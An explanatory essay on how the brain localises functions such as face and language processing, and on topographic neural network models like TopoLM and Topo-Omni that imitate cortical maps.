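Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) let researchers study the question in healthy people. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In 1997, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun compared responses to faces with responses to common objects. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces. This area is known as the fusiform face area. They then tested each person's area with new comparisons, such as faces with houses and faces with hands, and it still responded more to faces.

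This kind of preference is stronger evidence than most brain-imaging studies provide. Kanwisher distinguishes regional specificity, where a function activates one region more than others, from functional specificity, where a region responds to one function more than to others. The made-up responses below show how much the two can differ.

| Area | Faces | Houses | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
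| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose brain area A responds more to faces than to anything else, while area B responds equally to everything but more strongly to faces than A does. A study that only compared areas would link faces with B, even though only A responds selectively to them.

The face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to any other kind of object, with the fMRI signal typically rising by 2% for faces and 1% for other objects. Kanwisher stresses that researchers must measure this difference with different data from those they used to find the area, so that chance responses do not inflate it.

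Even defenders of specialised areas claim only that the face area carries out part of face recognition and does little else. Several other areas also prefer faces, including one further back in the brain and one near the front of the temporal lobe, and visual information has to pass through earlier areas first. Kanwisher allows that the face area might turn out to be a "fusiform face archipelago" of separate patches, which could still form one system. But the more these patches mingle with tissue that does something else, the less they resemble a brain area in the classic sense.

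### Overlapping patterns

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues proposed that the brain represents each kind of object by a pattern of weak as well as strong responses over a wide stretch of cortex. To test this, they scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images.

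1. Split each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs.
2. In each half, record the response of every voxel to each category, and subtract that voxel's average over all categories.
3. Correlate the pattern for one category in the even runs with the pattern for the same category in the odd runs.
4. Correlate it also with the pattern for a different category in the odd runs. If the match within the category is closer, count the identification as correct.

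The patterns identified the right category in 96% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The face area and its counterparts might have produced this result by themselves, so Haxby and colleagues removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories they were comparing. Accuracy fell only to 94%. Using only the voxels that responded most to faces, they still got 83%, and did better than chance for every category except shoes. The patterns also carried over from photographs to line drawings, which makes simple properties such as brightness an unlikely explanation.

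They concluded that the face area is part of a wider representation of all objects. Defenders of specialised areas reply that an experimenter may be able to read information from a pattern that the brain never uses. For instance, some cells in the face area might respond slightly more to bottles than to chairs because bottles are rounder. A computer could then use the area's activity to distinguish bottles from chairs, even if no other part of the brain relied on the difference.

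Interfering with the tissue tests this more directly. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through the face-selective region of a patient who had electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment. Faces appeared to distort, while other objects looked much the same. Kanwisher cites similar evidence for an area that responds to bodies, where magnetic stimulation through the skull impaired the perception of bodies but not of faces or object shapes. These results are hard to explain if all the tissue contributes equally to every category. Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that their own results do not settle how brain damage can destroy the recognition of faces alone.

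Spiridon and Kanwisher used similar methods in 2002 but got a different result. They reported that areas specialised for one category carry little information for telling other categories apart. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model on photographs from one of the earlier brain studies and analysed its activity in the same ways. Results from this single model were consistent with both studies, so neither result on its own is enough to determine how the brain is organised.

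### Networks located person by person

Language provides the best evidence for a specialised network. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, describe the language network as a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. These areas respond when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, listen to music or think about someone's mental state.

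Studies of brain damage support the same division. People with global aphasia lose nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. Those abilities therefore do not need the language network in adulthood, although language may have helped people acquire them in childhood.

Thinking about other people's thoughts activates a different set of areas, often called the theory-of-mind network. It includes areas where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain, and others along the midline. Researchers usually locate it by comparing responses to stories about false beliefs with responses to stories about outdated photographs. AlKhamissi and colleagues later used the same contrast on language models.

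By contrast, the areas of the multiple-demand network, which John Duncan named, respond to difficulty in many kinds of task. They lie in the frontal and parietal lobes. In 2013, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher showed that the same voxels in the same person become more active when arithmetic, remembering items or ignoring distractions gets harder. These areas have definite locations but no narrow function, so localisation does not imply specialisation.

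Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reported in 2018 that the more of the multiple-demand network a patient had lost, the worse the patient did on tests of solving new problems. Damage to the language network predicted difficulty in producing words. The amount of damage mattered within the multiple-demand network, much as Lashley had thought, but the kind of difficulty depended on which network was damaged.

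Averaging over people can easily hide these divisions, because the areas vary in position. For example, one person's language area might run from 0 to 10 mm along a strip of cortex and a multiple-demand area from 10 to 20 mm, while in a second person both lie 10 mm further along. In the average of the two, the stretch from 10 to 20 mm would appear to respond both to language and to difficult tasks, although neither person has any tissue that does. In 2012, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher found language-selective and multiple-demand regions side by side in Broca's area.

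For this reason, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and Conquer*, recommend using a functional localizer to find each area in each person, then testing hypotheses on new scans. Activity relates more consistently to areas defined this way than to fixed coordinates. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025) presents a single 14-minute scan that finds face, language, theory-of-mind and multiple-demand areas in one person.

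Friston and Henson (2006) object that measuring only the region a localizer selects cannot show that the response is specific to that region, because tissue elsewhere may respond in the same way. Analysing the whole brain as well partly meets this objection.

### Recordings from across the mouse brain

The most extensive evidence that much of the brain takes part in a single task comes from mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment. The laboratories used thin probes that detect the electrical signals of individual neurons. The probes picked up 621,733 signals, some of which mixed several neurons, and strict checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons. The main analyses cover 201 brain regions.

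In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, while a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a delay. How widely the brain represented the task depended on which part of it the researchers looked at:

- **Stimulus:** 0.5% of neurons distinguished a patch on the left from one on the right in the first 100 milliseconds. Even in the most responsive regions, such as visual cortex, the share was no more than about 10%.
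- **Choice:** 4% of neurons distinguished an upcoming left turn from a right turn in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain, well outside the cortex.
- **Feedback:** activity in nearly every region revealed whether the mouse had just received a reward.
- **Movement:** activity in 163 of the 201 regions revealed how fast the wheel was turning.

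The share for the stimulus is low partly because many of the visual neurons the probes reached respond only to a part of the screen where the patch never appeared.

The number of regions that seem to be involved also depends on the analysis. A decoder, which predicts a variable from the combined activity of many neurons, can detect signals too weak to show clearly in any single neuron, but its predictions can also rely on a different, correlated variable. Because the mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials, a decoder would be able to predict the side of the stimulus with about 81% accuracy from a region that carried only the choice. The single-neuron tests avoid this problem by comparing trials that differ in only one variable, and they found fewer regions that responded to the stimulus.

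Slow drifts in the recordings can also create false correlations. As a null model for wheel speed, Meshulam and colleagues used the recorded neurons to predict wheel speeds measured in other sessions, often with other mice, which those neurons could not have controlled. The predictions partly succeeded because mice tend to speed up and slow down in similar ways on every trial. The 163 regions include only those whose activity predicted wheel speed in their own session better than this null model did.

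Meshulam and colleagues argue that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. The recordings show choice signals in many systems before movement begins, but they do not show that the behaviour needs all of those systems. In some earlier experiments, silencing regions with decision-related activity had little effect on behaviour. The near-universal response to reward includes a rhythm of about ten cycles per second that follows the mouse's licking, so much of the response probably reflects the movements of drinking rather than reward itself.

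### What a voxel averages away

Probes in mice have a much finer grain than fMRI in people, where grain is the size of the smallest thing a method can distinguish. Haxby and colleagues used scans with a resolution of about 3.5 mm. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons in about half a litre of grey matter, so a cube 3.5 mm across holds around a million. The scanner combines the effects of their activity into a single number.

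An fMRI voxel reflects the average activity of many neurons, which can conceal specialised neurons completely. Suppose half the neurons in a piece of cortex fire 10 times a second for faces and twice for places, and the other half do the reverse. If the two kinds occupy separate voxels, the face voxel responds five times as strongly to faces as to places. If they are thoroughly mixed, every voxel averages 6 firings a second per neuron for both faces and places. The neurons are equally specialised in both layouts, but fMRI detects the specialisation only in the first.

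Random mixing does leave a small imbalance. With a million neurons, the number of face neurons typically differs from the number of place neurons by about 1,000. The voxel's responses to faces and places then differ by

8 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.008

spikes per second, or about 0.1% of the average of 6. This is far too small for a scanner to pick up.

If neurons of the same kind instead form randomly placed clusters of 10,000, the voxel holds 100 clusters. The typical imbalance is then 10 clusters, and the difference between responses grows to 0.8 spikes per second, or 13%. Such a voxel would look only mildly selective, but the pattern across many voxels could distinguish faces from places.

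Haxby and colleagues took the overlapping patterns to reflect an orderly layout, with details finer than the known areas, which are over a centimetre wide, but coarser than single columns of cells, which are under a millimetre. However, the calculation shows that even randomly placed clusters smaller than a voxel can produce a detectable signal. Overlapping patterns therefore don't show that individual neurons serve several categories. Nor does a voxel's strong preference show that every neuron in it shares that preference.

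### Specialised cells without patches

Neurons with different specialisations are thoroughly mixed in the visual cortex of rodents. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond best to edges at a particular angle. In cats and monkeys, neighbouring neurons usually respond best to similar angles, and the angle changes gradually across most of the surface. In 2005, Ohki and colleagues compared cats with rats using a microscope that shows the activity of individual cells. The rat neurons also responded clearly best to particular angles, but neurons that responded to different angles lay side by side in no apparent order. Neuroscientists call this a salt-and-pepper layout.

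The edge angles that two neurons prefer can differ by at most 90 degrees, because turning an edge by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged. If neurons are mixed at random, the preferences of any two will differ by 45 degrees on average, however close together the cells are. In a gradual map, close neighbours differ by much less on average. Later studies of mice found that near neighbours have somewhat similar preferences, so the mixing isn't completely random, but the arrangement is still far less orderly than the smooth maps of cats.

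Neighbouring parts of a rodent's visual cortex do, however, respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, as in other mammals. Destroying a small patch would impair vision of edges at every angle in one part of the scene, but there is no single patch whose loss would remove vision of vertical edges everywhere. The cortex is therefore localised for position but not for angle.

Cells in the mouse visual cortex can work as a group even though they are not clustered in patches. In 2019, Marshel and colleagues trained mice to tell vertical from horizontal stripes, then used light to activate selected neurons in the visual cortex. When they activated scattered neurons that respond most strongly to one angle, the mice behaved as if they had seen stripes at that angle.

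### Reaching and grasping in the motor cortex

The motor cortex is only roughly ordered by body part. Stimulating it electrically at different points moves different parts of the body, roughly in the order leg, trunk, arm, hand and face from the top of the brain towards the side. But the zones overlap, and researchers have found cells that connect to the finger muscles at points where stimulation moves the shoulder.

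Chehade (2024), in *The Spatiotemporal Organization of Motor Cortex Activity Supporting Manual Dexterity*, tested where neurons active during reaching and grasping fit into this map. He first stimulated the cortex of two macaque monkeys to mark out the arm and hand zones. As the monkeys reached for an object and gripped it, he recorded changes in the light reflected from the brain's surface, which show where activity rises. In further sessions, he recorded individual neurons at many points with an electrode that samples several depths at once.

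The activity was concentrated in patches that covered less than half of the arm and hand zones. Average activity did not differ detectably between the two zones, although a difference would be expected if arm cells simply handled reaching and hand cells handled grasping. But neurons that were most active in a particular phase of the movement were unevenly distributed across the zones, and activity for reaching was laid out differently from activity for grasping. The neurons were therefore spatially organised in a way that the map of body parts did not show.

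The estimate of "less than half" depends on how large a change in reflected light counts as activity. Some unevenness would also arise by chance. Neurons recorded by the same electrode tend to resemble one another, so a good null model for larger patches would shuffle whole recording sites between positions rather than individual neurons. With only two animals, it is also hard to know how much the layout varies between monkeys.

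### Objections to localisation

The argument about localisation has revived recently. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) describes rapid growth in methods that attribute mental functions to widely distributed networks, along with a persistent shortage of robust links between brain and behaviour. In *The tip of the iceberg* (2024), Noble, Curtiss and colleagues go further and call on researchers to adopt "anti-localizationism".

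One of their objections concerns the thresholds used in brain-imaging studies. Suppose a task changes activity by 0.8 standard deviations in one region and by 0.2 in the rest of the brain. In a study of 25 people, the expected t-values are 0.8 × √25 = 4 and 0.2 × √25 = 1. With a threshold of 3.1, the map will probably show one bright spot and very little else. In a study of 1,000 people, the expected values are about 25 and 6, so nearly the whole brain passes the threshold and the response looks distributed instead of localised, although the response itself is the same.

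Researchers usually guard against this by reporting the size of effects as well as their significance. In this example, one region responds four times as strongly as the others, however many people are tested. Kanwisher argues that we learn more about what a region does from a factor that doubles its response than from one that changes it slightly. However, Haxby and colleagues showed that weak responses can also carry information, so a small effect may still be important.

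Noble and colleagues also cite reviews of many studies in which most brain regions seem to take part in several kinds of thinking, which is called neural reuse. The multiple-demand network shows that some of this overlap is real, but some may come from averaging over people whose areas lie in slightly different places. Such averaging can make Broca's area appear to serve both language and general problem-solving. Evidence for reuse is much stronger if it comes from the same voxels in the same person, and stronger still if it comes from the same neurons.

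Another objection to localisation is that different systems can support the same function, which biologists call degeneracy. For example, some people recover language after losing tissue that had served it. This may be because a second system could already support language, or because the brain reorganised over months. Reorganisation is compatible with language having had a definite place before the injury. Lasting global aphasia also shows that the brain cannot always compensate for lost tissue.

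Finally, Noble and colleagues argue that what a region does depends on its context, including the state of the network around it. The face area does respond differently depending on what a person attends to, and it becomes active when someone only imagines a face. Its activity is therefore flexible, but in both cases it still concerns faces. A region that dealt with faces in one context and sums in another would be a better counterexample. *Structure–function relationships across scales* (2026) similarly warns that the fixed borders in brain atlases can hide this kind of flexibility.

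The two sides partly agree. Noble and colleagues reject equipotentiality and expect sensory processes to be more specialised than complex thought, while Kanwisher treats specialisation as a matter of degree. They differ most over higher abilities. Noble and colleagues expect functions that evolved or developed recently to be harder to localise, because these functions reuse older tissue. Reading is a difficult case for this prediction. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved an area for it, yet literate adults have a small region that responds selectively to written words. The region presumably served another purpose in people who never learned to read, so it is an example of older tissue being reused and becoming specialised.

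## Why neighbouring cortical neurons share functions, and models built to do the same

A brain area is a patch of tissue, so it can exist only if neurons with similar functions lie close together. Nothing favours this arrangement in an ordinary artificial network, because the units in a layer can swap places without changing the output. But cortical neurons take up space, connect through fibres of different lengths, and grow in tissue whose properties vary gradually from place to place. Researchers have used each of these facts to explain why similar neurons form patches, and some have built artificial networks that imitate these patches.

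### The cost of wiring

An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, uses space and energy along its whole length. If every pair of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons had its own fibre, 1 cm long and 0.0003 mm thick, the fibres would fill about 90,000 cubic metres. Most pairs therefore cannot have a direct connection, and keeping the existing connections short saves space and energy.

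Placing similar neurons together can shorten the connections between them. Suppose a row of six neurons has three face cells (F) and three place cells (P), and each cell connects to the others of its own kind. In the order FFFPPP, the connections among the face cells have lengths 1, 1 and 2, as do those among the place cells, for a total of 8. In the order FPFPFP, every length doubles and the total is 16. If each cell connected to all five others, however, the total would be 35 in any order. The saving therefore depends on similar neurons connecting more with one another than with other neurons.

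An ordinary artificial network doesn't need longer wiring to connect units that are farther apart. A weight between two units takes up the same memory wherever they are in their layers, and each MLP neuron can receive input from every coordinate of the residual stream.

The need to limit wiring explains where specialised neurons lie better than it explains why they exist. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, note that theorists have attributed specialised brain regions to limits on connectivity and to the geometry of the cortical sheet. But in *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), they found that artificial networks can develop specialised groups of units without anatomical constraints. This happened in tasks where the right response depends on context, and only when the input was low-dimensional,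 meaning that a few numbers could describe most of its variation. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, describe another way modules can arise, through a training penalty based on the randomness of neural firing. Results like these can explain why units separate into groups, but units in the same group need not be neighbours.

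The pressure to save wiring does not always produce patches of similar cells. Rats and mice face the same pressure, yet their visual cortex mixes cells that prefer different edge angles.

### Gradients and local competition

Even if patches save wiring, a growing brain needs a process to form them. The biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that a chemical's concentration changes gradually across the tissue, and that cells turn on different genes above and below certain levels. Body segments in fruit fly embryos form this way. In Alan Turing's alternative, each active cell excites its closest neighbours and suppresses those slightly further away, so small random differences can grow into regularly spaced spots or stripes. Medical Xpress (2024) describes theoretical and experimental research in which a similar balance of local activation and suppression shaped activity in the developing cortex.

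Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) combine the two ideas in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* to explain how grid cells are organised. As an animal moves around, each of these neurons fires at regularly spaced points that form a triangular grid. Properties such as the width of the cells' connections seem to change smoothly along the strip of cortex that contains them, but the grid spacing jumps between a few values. Cells with the same spacing form a module.

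Khona and colleagues simulated a sheet of neurons that mostly inhibit their neighbours. When the reach of this inhibition increased smoothly across the sheet, the spacing of the activity pattern also increased smoothly, and no modules formed. They then added a second local interaction with a uniform reach, slightly wider than the inhibition's widest reach. The sheet split into a few modules, each much larger than the reach of either interaction.

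The mechanism is called peak selection. The fixed interaction favours certain spacings, and the graded one determines which of them appears at each point. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the fixed interaction favours spacings of 30, 40 and 60, while the graded one sets a target that rises smoothly from 30 to 60. If each point takes the favoured spacing nearest its target, the spacing is 30 until the target reaches 35, then 40 until it reaches 50, and 60 from there on, so a smooth change produces two sharp borders. The ratios between successive spacings in this example are 4:3 and 3:2, and the theory predicts that the ratios in real modules are also close to those of adjacent whole numbers.

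When the researchers fed the sheet a signal for the animal's speed and direction, the activity patterns in different modules moved independently, even though the connections were as continuous across the borders as anywhere else. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, a larger system has the same number of modules, each of them larger, and there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the grid spacing does. An earlier model, in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, also started from a smooth gradient and produced modules by coupling a series of 12 networks along the strip.

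Grid modules differ in spatial scale rather than in the kind of task they serve, so peak selection doesn't yet explain why faces and places have separate areas. But it shows that sharp borders can form without a genetic boundary or any pressure to save wiring.

### Training neighbours to respond alike

Topographic models usually skip both growth and wiring, and train a network directly towards a smooth layout. The main steps are as follows.

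1. Give every unit in a layer a fixed position on a grid.
2. Run a batch of inputs through the network and compute how strongly the activities of each pair of units correlate.
3. Calculate a spatial loss, which is low if close pairs correlate more than distant ones.
4. Add it to the ordinary task loss, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied this to a language model similar to GPT-2. Their spatial loss for a layer is

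SL = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

where r is the list of correlations between pairs of units, d is the list of inverse distances between the same pairs, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. The loss runs from 0 to 1. For three units in a row, the inverse distances are 1 for each adjacent pair and 0.5 for the two ends. If adjacent units correlate at 0.6 and the ends at 0.2, the two lists match perfectly and the loss is 0. If adjacent units correlate at 0.2 and the ends at 0.6, the loss is 1.

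The full objective is the task loss plus 2.5 times the spatial loss of every attention and MLP step. The task loss is needed because the spatial loss doesn't specify what the network should compute. To save time, Rathi and colleagues calculate the spatial loss on five small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods of each grid rather than on all pairs of units.

Each layer of TopoLM also has its own random arrangement of units. Without this, the model passed one spatial pattern from layer to layer instead of learning a map for each. TopoLM therefore has 24 separate sheets, two for each of its 12 layers, rather than one continuous surface.

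### Moran's I

A map of responses may look clustered to the eye, so researchers use Moran's I to measure how similar neighbours are:

I = (N/W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of units, xᵢ is the value of unit i (such as its preference for faces), and x̄ is the average value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. Two neighbours add to I if their values are both above or both below the average, and reduce it if one is above and the other below.

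If a row of six units has three with the value 1 and three with the value 0, the average is 0.5. Every unit is 0.5 above or below it, so the denominator is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. There are five neighbouring pairs, each counted in both directions, so W is 10 and N/W is 0.6.

| Order | Pairs alike | Pairs different | Double sum | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 × (4 − 1) × 0.25 = 1.5 | 0.6 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 0.6 |
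| 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 × (0 − 5) × 0.25 = −2.5 | 0.6 × (−2.5) / 1.5 = −1 |

Randomly ordered units have an average I of −1/(N − 1), which is −0.2 for six units and almost 0 for a large sheet. One can test a real map by shuffling its values among the positions and counting how often I is at least as high as in the original. Six units are too few for this test, because 2 of the 20 possible orders reach 0.6, which gives a p-value of 0.1.

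Unlike the measures of concentration by depth, Moran's I makes sense only for a network with an added layout.

### Smooth maps in language models

Rathi and colleagues compared TopoLM with a model they trained the same way but without the spatial loss. For the contrast between verbs and nouns, Moran's I was 0.48 in TopoLM, 0.11 in the other model, and 0.96 in fMRI data from 22 people.

Much of the gap between TopoLM and the brain may come from the blurring in fMRI. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the models' activity to imitate fMRI, TopoLM's value rose to 0.81, but the ordinary model's also rose, to 0.60. Blurring makes neighbouring points look more alike regardless of what the neurons are doing, so a high value from fMRI doesn't show that single neurons are as strongly clustered by function.

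TopoLM also reproduced the results of an earlier brain-imaging study, which had found separate responses to verbs and nouns for concrete words, such as "knit" and "goose", but not for abstract ones, such as "heal" and "clue". In TopoLM, Moran's I was 0.80 for the concrete words and 0.23 for the abstract ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 in the ordinary model. Using sentences and strings of non-words, Rathi and colleagues also found several clusters of language units. As in the brain, the clusters responded similarly to one another across different kinds of text. Unlike the human language network, however, they did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The same was true of the ordinary model, so the spatial loss was not the cause.

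*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricts connections instead of using a spatial loss to reward similarity between neighbouring units. When a transformer computes attention, it compares one token's query vector with another token's key vector. In Topoformer, the entries of both vectors lie on grids, and each key entry is compared with a local pool of query entries rather than a single one. A locally connected layer also replaces the fully connected one that normally follows attention. Smooth maps developed, and were clearest for broad distinctions of meaning, such as living and non-living things. Preferences for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences were much weaker.

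A smooth map need not contain specialised units, because weak preferences, like strong ones, can vary smoothly over a sheet. When Rathi and colleagues tested a Topoformer on the verb–noun contrast, its Moran's I was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, but only about 11% of its units responded significantly differently to verbs and nouns.

### Topo-Omni's single sheet

In June 2026, AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the method to Topo-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has a vision part and an audio part of 32 layers each, and a language part of 36 layers that combines their outputs. After every layer, they inserted a matrix that maps the layer's activity onto a small rectangular sheet, and another that maps it back before the next layer. The first matrix starts close to the identity matrix, which would leave the activity unchanged, so the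 model keeps its abilities when training begins.

They then joined the rectangles into one surface. Each part's layers are arranged in order along one axis, with the vision and audio sheets side by side and the language sheet on top. Units in adjacent layers can therefore be neighbours, which is impossible in TopoLM. They fixed the order of the layers and the arrangement of the three parts in advance, so training could determine only the layout within these limits.

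The model has two losses:

- **Spatial loss:** the same formula as in TopoLM, applied to 100 random neighbourhoods at each step. The closeness of two units is 1/(1 + distance), where distance is the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations. Some neighbourhoods cross the borders between layers or between vision, sound and language.
- **Task loss:** a measure of how well the model reproduces captions for 4,364 videos. The original Qwen model wrote the captions, so this loss holds Topo-Omni close to its starting abilities.

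The spatial loss counts 20 times in the total. Neither loss uses brain data or labels such as "face".

### The regions that appeared

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the functional localizers that neuroscientists use on people to the model. They found clusters for faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written words in the vision part, and for speech and voices in the audio part. The language part had clusters for language, demanding arithmetic and reasoning about other minds. Neighbouring units also preferred neighbouring positions in the image in part of the vision sheet, and similar pitches in the audio sheet.

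The strength of these preferences, measured by d′ (the difference between a region's mean responses, divided by their spread), varied widely. It was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic, 0.36 for faces, 0.15 for other minds and 0.14 for objects. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the face region's responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the fusiform face area. The body region's correlation with its human counterpart was 0.38, which was not significant. These comparisons used scans of six people.

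The visual results also depend on searching for visual regions only within the vision part, as neuroscientists search within visual cortex. Without that restriction, the researchers also found clusters for visual categories in the language part. Unlike the brain, the sheet had no clear pinwheels (the circular arrangements of edge preferences found in monkeys and cats) and no single gradient from low to high pitch.

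### The same model without the spatial loss

AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the same videos without the spatial loss to test what it contributed. This control had a similar number of selective units, with similarly strong preferences, but they were scattered over the sheet. The spatial loss therefore arranged the specialised units but wasn't needed to create them. The regions' responses resembled human responses about equally in the two models, with average rank correlations of 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the control.

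The researchers measured clustering with island Moran's I. They kept only the units that responded significantly, blurred the map to imitate fMRI, and computed the measure within each connected island separately. Topo-Omni had a higher average than the control for every function tested. For voices, its islands did not differ significantly from those in brain data from 218 people, whereas the control's islands had far lower values (t = −24.6). The degrees of freedom in these tests imply 79 islands in Topo-Omni and 418 in the control, so Topo-Omni's selective units formed far fewer and larger groups, even though the two models had similar numbers of them.

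The advantage was large for sights and sounds but much smaller for language, arithmetic and reasoning about other minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained the sheet on video and sound but tested these three functions with written text. Playing the model the same sentences as speech could test this explanation. Weak selectivity may also contribute, at least for reasoning about other minds. No unit passed the significance threshold for that function, so the researchers had to relax the threshold they used for the others.

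The scattered control doesn't show whether functions gather at certain depths. If most face units lay in five layers, they would form a denser band on the sheet but could still look scattered within it.

### Driving and suppressing the face region

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether Topo-Omni's regions affect its answers. For faces, they computed

v = (mean activity for faces) − (mean activity for other categories)

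over the selected units, and added a multiple of v to the units' activity while the model looked at an image. A positive multiple pushes the activity towards its usual pattern for faces, and a negative one pushes it away.

When they drove 15% of the face-selective units in this way, the model identified nearly every image as a face. Driving the body, scene and object regions had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part reduced face identification almost to zero, while the model still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the regions for those other categories barely affected face identification.

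This is good evidence that the face units matter specifically for faces, because the comparison was with other categories' regions, a more demanding test than a comparison with random units. But subtracting v, like ablating with counterfactual values, also pushes the model towards wrong answers, so the collapse may overstate how much the model depends on these units' normal activity.

The tests also don't show that the units have to be neighbours. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that localizers allow similar interventions in ordinary models. Repeating the experiment on the control model's scattered face units would show whether clustering changes the effect. A compact region does offer a closer parallel with brain stimulation, which reaches whatever tissue lies near the electrode.

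The group also used Topo-Omni to search for undiscovered regions in the human brain. They grouped segments of short videos by content, looked for groups that activated particular parts of the model's sheet, and then examined fMRI data from 83 people who had watched the same videos. Animals and natural landscapes each activated patches towards the front of the brain, mostly on the right. However, all 135 animal segments came from a single nature film and all 105 landscape segments from a single mountain-biking video, so anything else distinctive about those two videos could have caused the responses.

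### The cost in performance

A spatial constraint restricts what a network can learn, so it should reduce performance somewhat. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) say in *TopoNets* that earlier attempts often had to give up performance to gain topography, and they propose a different spatial loss to reduce this problem in both vision and language models. The table compares the three models described here with their non-topographic controls. Scores are percentages or points out of 100, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

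| Model | Test | Control | Topographic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topoformer | GLUE (sentence understanding) | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP (grammar) | 76 | 71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE (sentence understanding) | 65 | 68 |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench (images, sound and text) | 43.7 | 43.8 |

TopoLM scored five points lower than its control on grammar, which is not trivial, although Rathi and colleagues say its layout barely reduces performance. It was also worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 21.6 compared with 19.4 for the control. Rathi's team suggests that it did better on GLUE because the spatial loss reduced overfitting. Topoformer and its control both have a single attention head, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of that restriction. A standard version with several heads scored 78.1, nearly three points higher than Topoformer.

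Topo-Omni shows no measurable drop in performance, and it predicted brain responses as well as its control in 11 of 12 visual regions. This is less surprising than it would be for a model trained from scratch, because Topo-Omni started with Qwen's abilities and its task loss favoured keeping them.

### Charging for distance directly

Some recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, are trained with a more literal penalty on wiring. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used recordings and microscope images of nearly 12,000 neurons from the visual cortex of one mouse. They trained 11 versions of a network on three simple decision tasks, 20 times each. In the most complete versions, each unit had the position of a real neuron, and the starting weights were based on how strongly the real neurons'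 activity was correlated. The training penalty multiplied each connection's strength by its length and by a measure of how easily signals pass between the two units through the whole network.

The starting weights helped most. Using real positions instead of an artificial grid improved results further. One of the complete versions reached 92%, 87% and 95% accuracy on the three tasks. Several versions also developed distinct groups of strongly connected units, with a modularity score of 0.4–0.5, compared with about 0.1 for less constrained versions.

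But the results give little support to the idea that performance depends on similar units being neighbours. When Shakiba and colleagues shuffled the starting weights so that they no longer matched the neurons' positions, the network did just as well. High modularity didn't guarantee good performance either. A version with real positions and the full penalty but ordinary starting weights was among the most modular, yet did poorly on two of the three tasks.

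### What a built-in cluster can explain

TopoLM and Topo-Omni were trained to make neighbouring units respond alike, so finding clusters in them explains little. AlKhamissi and colleagues answer that the spatial loss did not specify which functions should have clusters. Regions for faces, voices and language all formed under one rule, without brain data, and they take this as evidence that a single pressure could organise much of the cortex. They regard smoothness as an easily computed substitute for short wiring. They also accept that developmental gradients, the statistics of the input and other influences probably contribute, and that they cannot separate these influences using Topo-Omni.

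This answer is only partly convincing. The control already had face-selective units, whose activity presumably rises and falls together across images. A loss that moves correlated units together would be expected to cluster them, along with any other correlated units, including groups that form no area in the brain. Predictions that could have failed are more informative, such as TopoLM's weak clustering for abstract words. Sander and Hasson (2026), in *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, found that two task objectives led to similar accuracy but different maps, so a match with the brain's layout depends on both the task objective and the spatial rule.

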